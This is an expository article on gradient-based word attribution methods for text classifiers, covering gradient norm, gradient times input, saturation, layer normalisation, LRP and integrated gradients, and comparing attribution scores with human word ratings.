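# Gradient-based word attribution in text classifiers and its validation against human ratings of words

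## Text classifiers, attribution scores and human word ratings

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label or a score to a passage of text. It might label a film review positive or negative, label a comment toxic or harmless, or score how strongly a speech urges people to act. Many classifiers are neural networks with a hundred million or more adjustable numbers, and their output does not include an explanation. Gradient-based word attribution methods divide that output among the words of the passage, using the derivative of the output with respect to the numbers that represent each word inside the network. Each word receives an *attribution score*, a number for how much the word contributed to one output on one text.

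Researchers sometimes compare attribution scores with human judgements of the same words. Psychologists have collected ratings of single words on properties such as concreteness (roughly, how far a word refers to something one can see or touch). These ratings are easy to correlate with attribution scores, but the correlation is harder to interpret, and its interpretation depends on what exactly the scores are.

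### From text to probability

Many of the classifiers in this literature are based on BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented as a general starting point for language tasks (*BERT*, 2018). A tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and the tokenizer splits less common words into several pieces, so "unmotivated" may become three. The model then looks up a vector for each token, 768 numbers long in the smaller version of BERT, and adds vectors for the token's position and the sentence it belongs to. The resulting input vector is the token's *embedding*.

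The token vectors then pass through twelve layers, each of which updates every vector with information from all the others. Devlin and colleagues place one extra token, which stands for no word, at the front of every text. After the last layer, this token's vector serves as a summary of the whole text. An output layer multiplies the summary by a table of weights to produce the classifier's raw score for each class, called the *logit*.

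A final function turns logits into probabilities. With two classes it is often the sigmoid, $p = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, where $f$ is the logit. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of 5 gives 0.993. Raising the logit from 5 to 7 adds less than one percentage point, so a word can change the logit considerably while barely changing the probability. With more than two classes the usual function is the softmax, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum. To turn BERT into a classifier, one adds the output layer and fine-tunes the model, adjusting all the weights on labelled examples.

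Large language models like those behind chatbots can now classify text from a written instruction. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, found that these models often matched or surpassed fine-tuned BERT-type models, but judged the smaller models more practical for annotating text in bulk. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared fine-tuned classifiers with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, on four English benchmarks. The classifiers did about as well, and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. For attribution, access matters more than price, because computing a gradient requires the model's weights. Anyone can download BERT's weights, whereas a commercial interface typically returns little more than the answer.

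### What the gradient measures

Training a network uses gradients with respect to its weights, which measure how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. Gradient-based attribution holds the weights fixed and measures how an output, such as the logit for a class, would change if the input changed slightly. A word can't change by a small amount, but its embedding can, because it is a list of numbers. Suppose embeddings had only two entries, and that in some review the logit for "positive" had the gradient (−2, 1) at the token "dull". Raising the first entry by 0.01 would lower the logit by about 0.02, and raising the second by 0.01 would raise the logit by about 0.01. A real gradient has as many entries as the embedding, and one backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all tokens.

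An early application to language, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, gives the reasoning. The score $S_c$ for class $c$ is a complicated function of an embedding $e$, but close to the actual embedding a straight line approximates it:

$$S_c(e) \approx w^\top e + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e}$$

Here $w$ is the gradient and $b$ is a constant. Within that small neighbourhood, the classifier behaves like a weighted sum with the gradient as its weights, so the output is sensitive to changes in the directions where $w$ has large entries. Li and colleagues trained three small recurrent networks (a design older than BERT's) on sentiment and plotted the absolute value of each gradient entry. For "I hate the movie", all three networks had their large gradients at "hate".

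Gradients worked less well on the longer sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the simplest of the three networks, only the second clause had large gradients. Yet the network labelled the whole sentence very negative and the second clause alone positive. The first clause must therefore have determined the sentence's label, even though small changes to it would hardly have changed the output. The gradient directly measures sensitivity to small changes, which is different from contribution to the output. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path of inputs, is partly a response to this difference.

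The gradient at a token also passes back through every layer, and each layer mixes information from different tokens. The gradient therefore depends on the whole text, so "dull" will generally have a different gradient in each review that contains it.

### What an attribution score claims

In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define attribution narrowly as splitting a single prediction into contributions from its features, which for text are tokens or words. They argue that every method has to make assumptions, explicitly or by default, about matters such as what it would mean for a word to be absent and what the prediction should be compared with. They also distinguish attribution from causal effect. An attribution score is not a forecast of what the classifier would return if the word were removed, although people often read it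 that way.

Attribution methods define importance differently, so they can rank the same word in opposite ways even when each is calculated correctly. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four common methods to one sentence and one BERT sentiment classifier. The token "eastwood" had the highest score in the sentence by gradient length, the lowest by the dot product of gradient and embedding, and a middling one by integrated gradients. The fourth method, which does not use gradients, also ranked it last. A developer checking whether the classifier treated actors' names as evidence of quality could have found support for either answer.

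People accept this because the scores may offer information that accuracy figures cannot, most simply which words a label depends on. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, built a system that rewrites a text as little as possible until a classifier changes its label, using gradients to choose which words to rewrite. On film reviews, the edits averaged 17.3 per cent of the review's length. The figure rose to 25.7 per cent when the rewriting model was trained with randomly chosen words instead. So the gradients carried usable information about which words the label depended on, at least for that classifier.

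Word attribution can also help show when a classifier relies on cues unrelated to its task. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, fine-tuned four models to sort posts into normal, depression, anxiety and stress. On held-out posts from the training collection, all four had an area under the curve of about 0.98, where 1 is perfect separation of the classes and 0.5 is chance. On Reddit and Twitter posts, all four fell to between 0.60 and 0.70, even though two of them had earlier been trained on data that included comments from the same Reddit collection. Pall and Yadav then scored words by the length of the gradient and compared the ten highest-scoring words across platforms. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and class, the lists had no word in common. This is consistent with a classifier having learnt wording typical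 of one website, but it is weak evidence on its own, because the posts differed greatly in length and vocabulary, and a word that never appears on Twitter cannot score highly there.

Word-level scores could also help social scientists study how people express agency, meaning a person's orientation towards goals and capacity to plan and reach them. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) work on this construct in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. A model named BERTAgent already gives a text a single agency score, but that score doesn't show which words produced it. Word-level scores would, though they need careful interpretation. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026), which concerns a dictionary that sorts words into named psychological categories, warns that readable feature names are not by themselves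 evidence that a model uses the constructs they name. A gain in prediction may come from the construct or from statistical regularities that correlate with it. Similarly, a list of high-scoring words that seem related to agency is not by itself evidence that the model uses agency.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Attribution scores can be judged by their *faithfulness*, which is how well they reflect what the classifier used, or by their *plausibility*, which is how well they agree with what people consider important. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often confused the two, and that the worst case is a plausible but unfaithful explanation, because people will act on it.

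Word attribution scores can seem right to readers without reflecting how a classifier works. In Ross and colleagues' experiments, a classifier that was right on 95.9 per cent of test reviews labelled one film review positive. The reviewer praised the depth of the characters, called the acting "outstanding" and the film fun, and ended with "7/10". When an editing system changed "7/10" to "4/10" and left all the praise in place, the label changed to negative. Nearly any reader would accept attribution scores for the original review that put the weight on "impressed", "outstanding" and "fun". Scores that put almost all the weight on "7/10" would look like a malfunction, but they would be much closer to how the classifier works.

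Because one flipped review might not be representative, Ross and colleagues looked at 902 reviews in which a very small edit had changed the classifier's label. The editing system replaced some tokens, including written ratings, far more often than their frequency would predict. It replaced high ratings when the target label was negative and "4/10" when the target was positive. It also replaced ordinary sentiment words such as "horrible" and "enjoyable" unusually often, so the classifier still made some use of the prose. Ross and colleagues conclude only that the classifier may ignore the rest of a review when a score is present.

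It is not surprising that a network learns this. *Thumbs up?*, the 2002 study that made film reviews a standard test of sentiment classification, took its labels from the reviewers' own ratings, so nobody had to label the reviews by hand. If the rating also stays in the text, the network can read the label from it. *Seeing stars*, a 2005 follow-up, removed explicit ratings from the reviews beforehand.

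Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already knew how the model worked they would not need the explanation. Asking them measures plausibility instead. Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the classifier, even though the highlights would not show how it made its decisions. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to intervene on the model or its input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which different tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model.

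### Ratings, marks and eye movements

Attribution scores can be compared with three kinds of human data. One is *word norms*, which are average ratings of single words given without any surrounding text. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) points out that a norm can be far off for a word used figuratively. "Anchor" keeps its high concreteness rating even in a review that calls an actress the anchor of the film.

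Passages that annotators mark in a text as support for a label are called *rationales*. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) gives "great movie" as a typical rationale for a positive review, and measures plausibility by agreement with rationales. Annotators can also be asked to mark passages without reference to a label. Aghababaei and colleagues used data in which the writers of 802 short appeals, and later 2,347 readers, highlighted the parts they thought most likely to move others to act.

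Eye tracking measures how long a reader looks at each word. *WebQAmGaze* (2023), a collection of webcam recordings, proposes it as a cheaper substitute for marking words by hand, since readers don't have to stop to annotate. In these recordings, people look longer at longer words, regardless of how much the words contribute to the meaning.

Of these, word norms are the least connected to the classifier. An annotator who marks "great movie" is answering a question about a particular review and label, whereas someone who rates the concreteness of "table" is judging the word without reference to any text or label. That rating is the same wherever the word appears, but each occurrence has its own attribution score, which depends on the text, the output and the method.

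Researchers have used attribution scores and human word ratings together to draw conclusions about models such as CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) predicted that words that are easier to visualise would have higher integrated-gradients scores, and reported that the scores correlated with ratings of concreteness and imageability (how readily a word calls up a mental picture). *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) compared average word importance with concreteness ratings for some 40,000 English words. It concluded that concrete concepts contribute more to CLIP's matching score than abstract ones, and that word frequency does not explain the difference. Both papers infer what the model relies on from a pattern across words. Anyone with a text classifier and a list of word ratings could make the same inference, which raises the question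 of what such a correlation shows about the classifier.

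## Scoring words by the gradient at the input

The simplest ways to turn a token's gradient into a single score are to take its length or to multiply it by the token's embedding. Write $e_t$ for the embedding of token $t$, $f$ for the output under study and $g_t = \partial f/\partial e_t$ for the gradient. The *gradient norm* is

$$\lVert g_t \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_d g_{t,d}^2}$$

and *gradient times input* is

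$$g_t \cdot e_t = \sum_d g_{t,d}\, e_{t,d}$$

where $d$ runs over the entries of the vector. The gradient norm is never negative. It measures how fast the output changes when the embedding moves a little in whichever direction has the most effect. Some researchers use the sum of absolute values or the squared length instead. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tried both and reported whichever did better.

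Gradient times input gives each word a positive or negative score. If the output were a linear function of the embedding, the score would equal the amount by which the output falls when the embedding shrinks to zero. The score is also the rate at which the output changes as the embedding is stretched, so a score of 0.5 means that making the embedding 1 per cent longer raises the output by about 0.005.

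### A classifier small enough to check

Suppose a classifier gives each word an embedding with two entries and computes the logit $s = \sum_t w \cdot e_t$, with $w = (2, -1)$. A sigmoid turns $s$ into the probability $p$ that a review is positive. For the text "soup was wonderful", the logit is 4 and the probability is 0.982. Because the logit is a sum, the word at position $t$ contributes exactly $w \cdot e_t$ to it.

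| Word | Embedding | Contribution to the logit | Gradient norm, on the probability | Gradient times input, on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | (1.0, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.0395 | 0.0088 |
| was | (0.2, 0.5) | −0.1 | 0.0395 | −0.0018 |
| wonderful | (1.5, −0.6) | 3.6 | 0.0395 | 0.0636 |
| Sum | | 4.0 | | 0.071 |

By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability at any word is $p(1-p)\,w$, which is 0.0177 × (2, −1), or about (0.035, −0.018). A word's embedding affects this gradient only through the total $s$, so all three words have the same gradient and the same norm. The norm cannot rank them, and its correlation with any human rating would be undefined. In a real network the gradient differs from token to token because the layers treat tokens differently, but the norm still leaves out the word's embedding, so it is a poor measure of what the word contributed.

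Gradient times input gets the order and signs of the three words' scores right but understates their combined effect. With every embedding at zero, the probability would be 0.5, so the words together raised it by 0.482. Their scores sum to 0.071, about a seventh of that increase.

### Saturation

The scores fall short because the sigmoid is almost flat at a logit of 4. Its slope, $p(1-p)$, is 0.25 at a logit of 0 and 0.0177 at a logit of 4. Most of the rise in probability happened on the steep part of the curve, but the gradient describes only the flat part where the text ended up, a problem called *saturation*. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) notes that when a model is confident, the gradient can shrink even at a token that is critical to the decision. It uses integrated gradients because their path also includes the steep part.

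Because of saturation, a word's score depends on the rest of the review. Adding a second "wonderful" raises the logit to 7.6 but lowers the score of each "wonderful" from 0.064 to 0.0018. With "wonderful" removed, "soup" in the remaining "soup was" scores 0.120, nearly twice what "wonderful" scored in the full sentence. Averaging a word's scores over many reviews therefore mixes the word's weight with the classifier's confidence. In this toy example, a word's average gradient norm reflects only the classifier's confidence about the reviews that contain it.

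Taking the gradient of the logit solves the problem here. The gradient is then $w$ for any text, and gradient times input gives 0.5, −0.1 and 3.6, which sum to 4. In a classifier with a softmax over several classes, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a word that raises all the logits equally gets a score for each class without affecting the label. Scoring words on the difference between two logits removes this shared effect. Arras and colleagues do this, as does *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of errors by large language models.

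In a deep network, using the logit avoids only the last flat curve, and earlier layers have others. Suppose the toy model had one more layer and its logit were 10 × (p − 0.5). That logit is 4.82 for "soup was wonderful", but the word scores computed from it sum to 0.71, the same shortfall as before.

Transformers contain curves like this in their attention layers. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens. The weights are a softmax over match scores, which measure how well one token's "query" vector fits another token's "key" vector. With two tokens, the weight on the first is the sigmoid of the gap between their match scores. A gap of 4 gives a weight of 0.982 and a slope of 0.0177, as in the toy example. *Echo* (2026) proves that in the limiting case, where all the weight falls on one token, the derivative with respect to the query is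 exactly zero. A word could therefore determine where the attention goes and get no credit for it through the query.

### What layer normalisation does

Layer normalisation causes a different problem for gradient times input, and one that remains even when no curve is flat. The operation subtracts the mean from a set of numbers and divides by their standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}}$$

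Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The numbers (1, 3, 5) become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), and so do (10, 30, 50). Rescaling the input leaves the output almost unchanged. Gradient times input, summed over the entries, equals the rate at which the output changes as the input is rescaled, so the sum must be almost zero.

In the example, suppose the output is the third normalised number, 1.22. Raising $x_3$ increases this output directly, but also raises the mean and the standard deviation, which offsets part of the increase. The three products of gradient and input are 0.10, −0.61 and 0.51. They cancel to zero, although they should account for the output of 1.22.

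Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the general result. Write $R(x_i) = x_i \,\partial f/\partial x_i$ for the score of a single number inside the network. A layer has *conservation* if the scores at its input sum to the scores at its output. For layer normalisation they proved

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}\right)\sum_i R(y_i) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}\sum_i R(y_i)$$

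When $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001 and the variance is 1, about one part in a hundred thousand remains. Ali and colleagues average over a channel's activations, whereas BERT averages over the entries of each token's vector, but the algebra is the same.

That detail matters for BERT, which normalises the sum of the word, position and segment vectors before the first layer. If the score uses the whole sum, the equation applies to each token separately, and every token's gradient times input is zero apart from $\varepsilon$ and rounding error. Many people multiply the gradient by the word's vector alone, which gives a nonzero score, but that score is just minus the score of the position and segment vectors, because the two must cancel. Using the output of this first normalisation instead avoids the token-by-token cancellation, though later layers contain the same operation. The gradient norm doesn't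 cancel in this way, because the gradient can be long even though it is at right angles to the summed vector.

Attention breaks conservation too. A token's vector enters an attention head twice, once as something to average and once in setting the weights, and the gradient credits it for both. Ali and colleagues write $x_i$ for the tokens that the head averages, $x'_j$ for the tokens that supply the queries (in BERT these are the same tokens in two roles), $y_j$ for the result and $q_{ij}$ for the match score. If the vectors and match scores average to zero under the attention weights, then

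$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^{\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

The last term is the error, which depends on the covariance between match scores and token vectors. Since the network computes the match scores from the vectors, there is no reason to expect this covariance to be zero. The error can have either sign, so some heads count for too much in the final scores and others for too little.

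Over a whole network, the sum of the scores then has little relation to the output. Ali and colleagues plotted the two against each other for a sentiment classifier and for a transformer that recognizes handwritten digits. For the digit transformer, they were almost anticorrelated.

### Holding factors constant

The remedy comes from *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), a method from 2015 that starts with the output and hands it down through the network one layer at a time. Each number passes its "relevance" to the numbers that produced it, in proportion to what each contributed. For an attention head the rule is

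$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\, R(y_j)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The shares for each $j$ add up to one, so nothing gets lost.

Ali and colleagues showed that one can apply these rules without programming them, by treating the attention weights and the factor $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}$ in layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass and then computing ordinary gradient times input. This doesn't change the classifier's predictions. In the example above, holding the standard deviation constant changes the three scores from 0.10, −0.61 and 0.51 to −0.20, −0.61 and 2.04, which sum to the required 1.22.

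The scores were tested by replacing every token of a text with a placeholder, restoring the tokens from the highest score to the lowest, and measuring the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. A larger area is better.

| Scores | SST-2 (film review sentences) | IMDB (full film reviews) | Tweets, hate detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.640 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.772 |
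| Attention weights constant | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.797 |
| Normalising factor constant | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.829 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.838 |

Nearly all the gain comes from layer normalisation. On IMDB, fixing attention alone made the scores slightly worse. Unmodified gradient times input also did far better than chance on all three datasets, so scores that don't sum to the model's output can still rank words usefully. However, these were not ordinary fine-tuned BERT models. For the two film-review datasets, Ali and colleagues took the tokenizer and embeddings from BERT, and their SST-2 classifier was right on 81.3 per cent of test sentences, compared with the 93.5 per cent that Devlin and colleagues reported for the smaller BERT.

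They also applied the method to a public sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and ranked the names in film reviews by score. "Lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed the prediction most strongly towards positive, and "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" towards negative. They argue that this method is less open to confounding than correlating names with predicted sentiment, because the scores separate a name's contribution from that of the surrounding words. This argument depends on the scores being accurate, and they did not swap the names to check whether the output changed.

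Holding the attention weights constant means that the tokens supplying the queries get no relevance through the head, so a word that works only by redirecting attention gets no credit. The modified gradient is also no longer the derivative of the classifier. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, held the normalising factors, attention weights and activation gates constant in several open language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Multiplying the modified gradients by the input embeddings then reproduced the model's final vector with an error of about one part in a million, which the ordinary gradient could not do. The match holds only at that exact input, so the modified scores divide up the output for one text but don't predict what a small change to the text would do.

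### Tests on newer models

The 2022 experiments left open how well the simple scores work on larger language models. Arras and colleagues tested them on a grammatical task in which a model chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and the verb's subject should determine the choice. They collected some 29,000 natural sentences, found the subjects with an automatic parser, and attributed the difference between the logits of the two verb forms to the input tokens. The table gives the percentage of correctly predicted sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

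| Method | BERT (base) | GPT-2 (small) | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Gradient norm | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| LRP, attention weights constant | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |

AttnLRP, a 2024 variant of LRP, also propagates relevance through the attention weights. It splits the relevance of a product equally between the two factors and uses gradient times input for the softmax. Gradient times input was no better than chance on GPT-2. The gradient norm, which fails completely in the toy example, tied for first on BERT but was almost at chance on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking of methods changes so much between model families. A score that works on one model may therefore fail on another. The test also depends on the assumption that a model that gets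 the verb right relied on the subject, which is likely but not certain.

Newer evidence on sentiment is worse for the simple scores. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, had Llama-3.1-8B judge IMDB reviews. They blanked out the highest-scoring tokens, then blanked out everything else, and combined the two effects on the probability of the right answer into one figure. Random scores got 1.49, the gradient 0.06, gradient times input 1.69 and integrated gradients 11.12. Their own method, which also propagates backwards through a partly frozen network, got 30.17. Gradient times input does not fail on every task, since it beat random scores by 29.15 to 1.75 on questions about a supplied paragraph. Still, if the simple scores from a similar model showed no correlation with concreteness, the most likely reason would be that they were mostly noise.

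The same corrections help inside the network. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) studied how much each internal component matters when a language model predicts who received an object in sentences such as "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a book to A". You can measure this directly by overwriting a component's activation with its value from a second prompt and rerunning the model. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, the usual gradient approximation had a correlation of 0.006 with the direct measurement. Replacing the gradient with LRP's coefficients raised the correlation to 0.956. This evidence is unusually strong because it comes from comparison with an actual intervention, but it concerns components rather than words.

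Researchers disagree about how strictly a method should conserve relevance. AttnLRP gives up some conservation at the softmax, but *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* uses it because its scores are more faithful than the alternatives. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in transformers that classify images. AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29 of the relevance, while constant attention weights kept 0.82. AttnLRP's rule was better at locating the object on a standard image transformer, but they chose constant weights so that the scores would be shares of the logit. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which applies transformers to gene activity, each variant outperformed the other on some models, and both beat integrated gradients and gradient times input. Going back to the plain gradient in attention layers seems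 to be the poorer choice, as it lowered a localisation score on images from 0.711 to 0.624 in *Playing the Network Backward* (2026).

Even with both of Ali and colleagues' corrections, some relevance is lost. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that part of the relevance belongs to a word's position and that earlier rules dropped this part. In models like BERT, they split the relevance of a token's embedding between its word vector and its position vector. On a Llama-2 model fine-tuned to classify IMDB reviews, including position raised the area under the restoration curve from 0.779 to 0.796. Position relevance alone scored 0.771, almost as much as AttnLRP. This complicates comparisons with human ratings of words, because a good part of a token's score may reflect its position.

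A failure of conservation is easy to miss. Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five newer image networks without adding rules for their special layers. The scores summed to zero on four networks and to three times the logit on the fifth. No error message appeared, and the highest score still fell on the right object in 80 to 98 per cent of images. Comparing the sum of the scores with the logit would have revealed the failure. But passing this check is only weak evidence that the individual scores are right, because a method that gave the whole logit to the first word of every text would also pass.

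## Integrated gradients: the formula, the baseline and the number of steps

Gradient times input fell short on "soup was wonderful" because it used the slope of the sigmoid at a single point, where the curve was already flat. *Integrated gradients* (IG) averages the slope over a path that ends at the text. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed the method and tried it on networks for images, text and molecules.

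The user first chooses a *baseline*, an input that stands for the absence of information. For text this is usually a row of identical vectors, one per token. The embeddings then move in a straight line from the baseline $e'$ to their actual values $e$, all at the same time. IG averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance that each entry has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d} = (e_{t,d}-e'_{t,d})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{t,d}}\bigl(e'+\alpha(e-e')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

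Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered, $t$ is the token and $d$ is the entry of its embedding. Adding up the formula's values over all $d$ gives the token's score.

In the toy classifier with a baseline of zeros, every embedding at $\alpha = 0.5$ is half its real length and the logit is 2 instead of 4. The sigmoid rises from 0.5 at a logit of 0 to 0.982 at a logit of 4, so its average slope is 0.482/4, or 0.1205, compared with 0.0177 at the end of the path. Multiplying each word's contribution to the logit by 0.1205 gives 0.060 for "soup", −0.012 for "was" and 0.434 for "wonderful". These sum to 0.482, the amount by which the words raised the probability.

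For a real network one has to approximate the integral by computing the gradient at $m$ points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d} \approx (e_{t,d}-e'_{t,d})\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{t,d}}\Bigl(e'+\tfrac{k}{m}(e-e')\Bigr)$$

This version takes the gradient at the end of each step (a right-hand sum). One can also take it at the midpoint. In the toy example, the choice matters a good deal when there are few steps.

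| Steps | Sum of the scores, right-hand | Sum of the scores, midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.420 |
| 4 | 0.364 | 0.483 |
| 20 | 0.459 | 0.482 |
| 300 | 0.480 | 0.482 |

With one right-hand step and a zero baseline, IG equals gradient times input, which gives the same 0.071 as before. The right-hand sums are too low because the curve flattens along the path, so the slope at the end of each step is below the average for that step. Twenty steps are just enough to come within 5 per cent of the correct total. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually achieved this accuracy on their networks, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass, so 300 steps take roughly 300 times as long as a plain gradient.

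### Why the scores add up

The property that the scores sum to the output at the text minus the output at the baseline is *completeness*. It follows from the chain rule. Write $F(\alpha)$ for the output at point $\alpha$ on the path. As $\alpha$ grows, every entry moves at the constant rate $e_{t,d}-e'_{t,d}$, so the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_{t,d} (e_{t,d}-e'_{t,d})\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{t,d}}$$

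Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the total change in the output equals the sum of all the IG scores.

The derivation assumes nothing about the network's internals, so completeness holds even with attention and layer normalisation, where gradient times input gave the wrong sums. The approximation can still fail. In the earlier layer-normalisation example, the inputs (1, 3, 5) give an output of 1.22. If all three inputs shrink towards zero, the output stays near 1.22 until they have almost vanished, so nearly all the change occurs in the first hundredth of the path from zero. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.00001, the exact scores sum to 1.22, but 20 right-hand steps give 0.002 and 300 steps give 0.34. The same would happen in BERT if one shrank the sum of the word, position and segment vectors. Shrinking only the word vector avoids this because the other two vectors stay unchanged.

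Sundararajan and colleagues started with a list of properties that any attribution method ought to have, rather than with completeness, because they could not tell from experiments whether strange scores came from a fault in the network or in the method. Under their *sensitivity* axiom, if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients violate this. For example, let $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Between the baseline $x=0$ and the input $x=2$, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at $x=1$, so the gradient at 2 is zero. Integrated gradients instead takes the average gradient along the path, which is a half, and multiplies it by the distance of 2 to get the correct score of 1.

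*Implementation invariance* requires that two networks with the same output for every input also get the same scores. Consider

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$$

$f$ and $g$ are the same function built in two ways. At $x_1=3$, $x_2=1$, with a baseline of zeros, IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT, a method that passes back differences in activation from a baseline instead of derivatives, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$. Layer-wise relevance propagation can also give different attributions for the same function. This is a fair objection in principle, but variants of layer-wise relevance propagation have outperformed IG in several of the tests described earlier, so a method that breaks this axiom can still be useful.

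The axioms also leave some choice of method. Any path from the baseline to the input yields scores that add up to the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues choose the straight line because it gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. Even so, they describe a case in which two reasonable methods give different scores, and they call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". In their example, the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). IG gives all the credit to the first number because it is smaller all along the path. Shapley values, which average over the possible orders of switching the features on, give each number half the credit.

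### Choosing what stands for a missing word

The baseline affects the scores even in a linear model. Suppose the baseline for every word in the toy classifier changes from zero to the vector (0.5, 0.5), which contributes 0.5 to the logit. The scores on the logit change from 0.5, −0.1 and 3.6 to 0, −0.6 and 3.1. "Soup" now scores 0 because it contributes as much to the logit as the baseline vector does, and "was" has the second-largest absolute score. Because the classifier is linear, the new baseline subtracts 0.5 from every word's score. A correlation between the signed scores and a human rating would therefore stay the same, but a correlation with the absolute scores could change. In a deep network the shift differs from word to word, so either correlation could change.

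The total also changes, from 4 to 2.5, because the new baseline already has a logit of 1.5. Cui and Fan (2026) make the same point about object detection networks in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. Such a network still returns boxes and class scores for an entirely black image, so attribution scores measure the change from that response, not the whole output.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores can be read as shares of the output. The baseline should also contain no signal, because someone could alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, and it would still show a microscope. For text they favour embeddings of all zeros, though they acknowledge that no real text has such embeddings. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero would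 represent a word with no importance. This argument is weaker for BERT, because the position and segment vectors remain and the layers above never receive a vector of zeros.

Three other baselines are common. The *mask* baseline uses the embedding of the token that replaces hidden words during BERT's pretraining. The *padding* baseline uses the embedding of the token added to short texts to make all texts in a batch the same length, which the model is normally set to ignore. The *mean* baseline uses the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary. In its summary of earlier work, *FRInGe* (2026) describes baselines as encoding different notions of "missingness". Expected Gradients avoids relying on a single baseline by averaging the scores over many baselines drawn from the data. If these were other reviews, a word's score would describe how it differs from what reviews usually contain,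 which is reasonable to measure but is not the same as the word's absence. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists more than half a dozen methods that change the baseline or the path.

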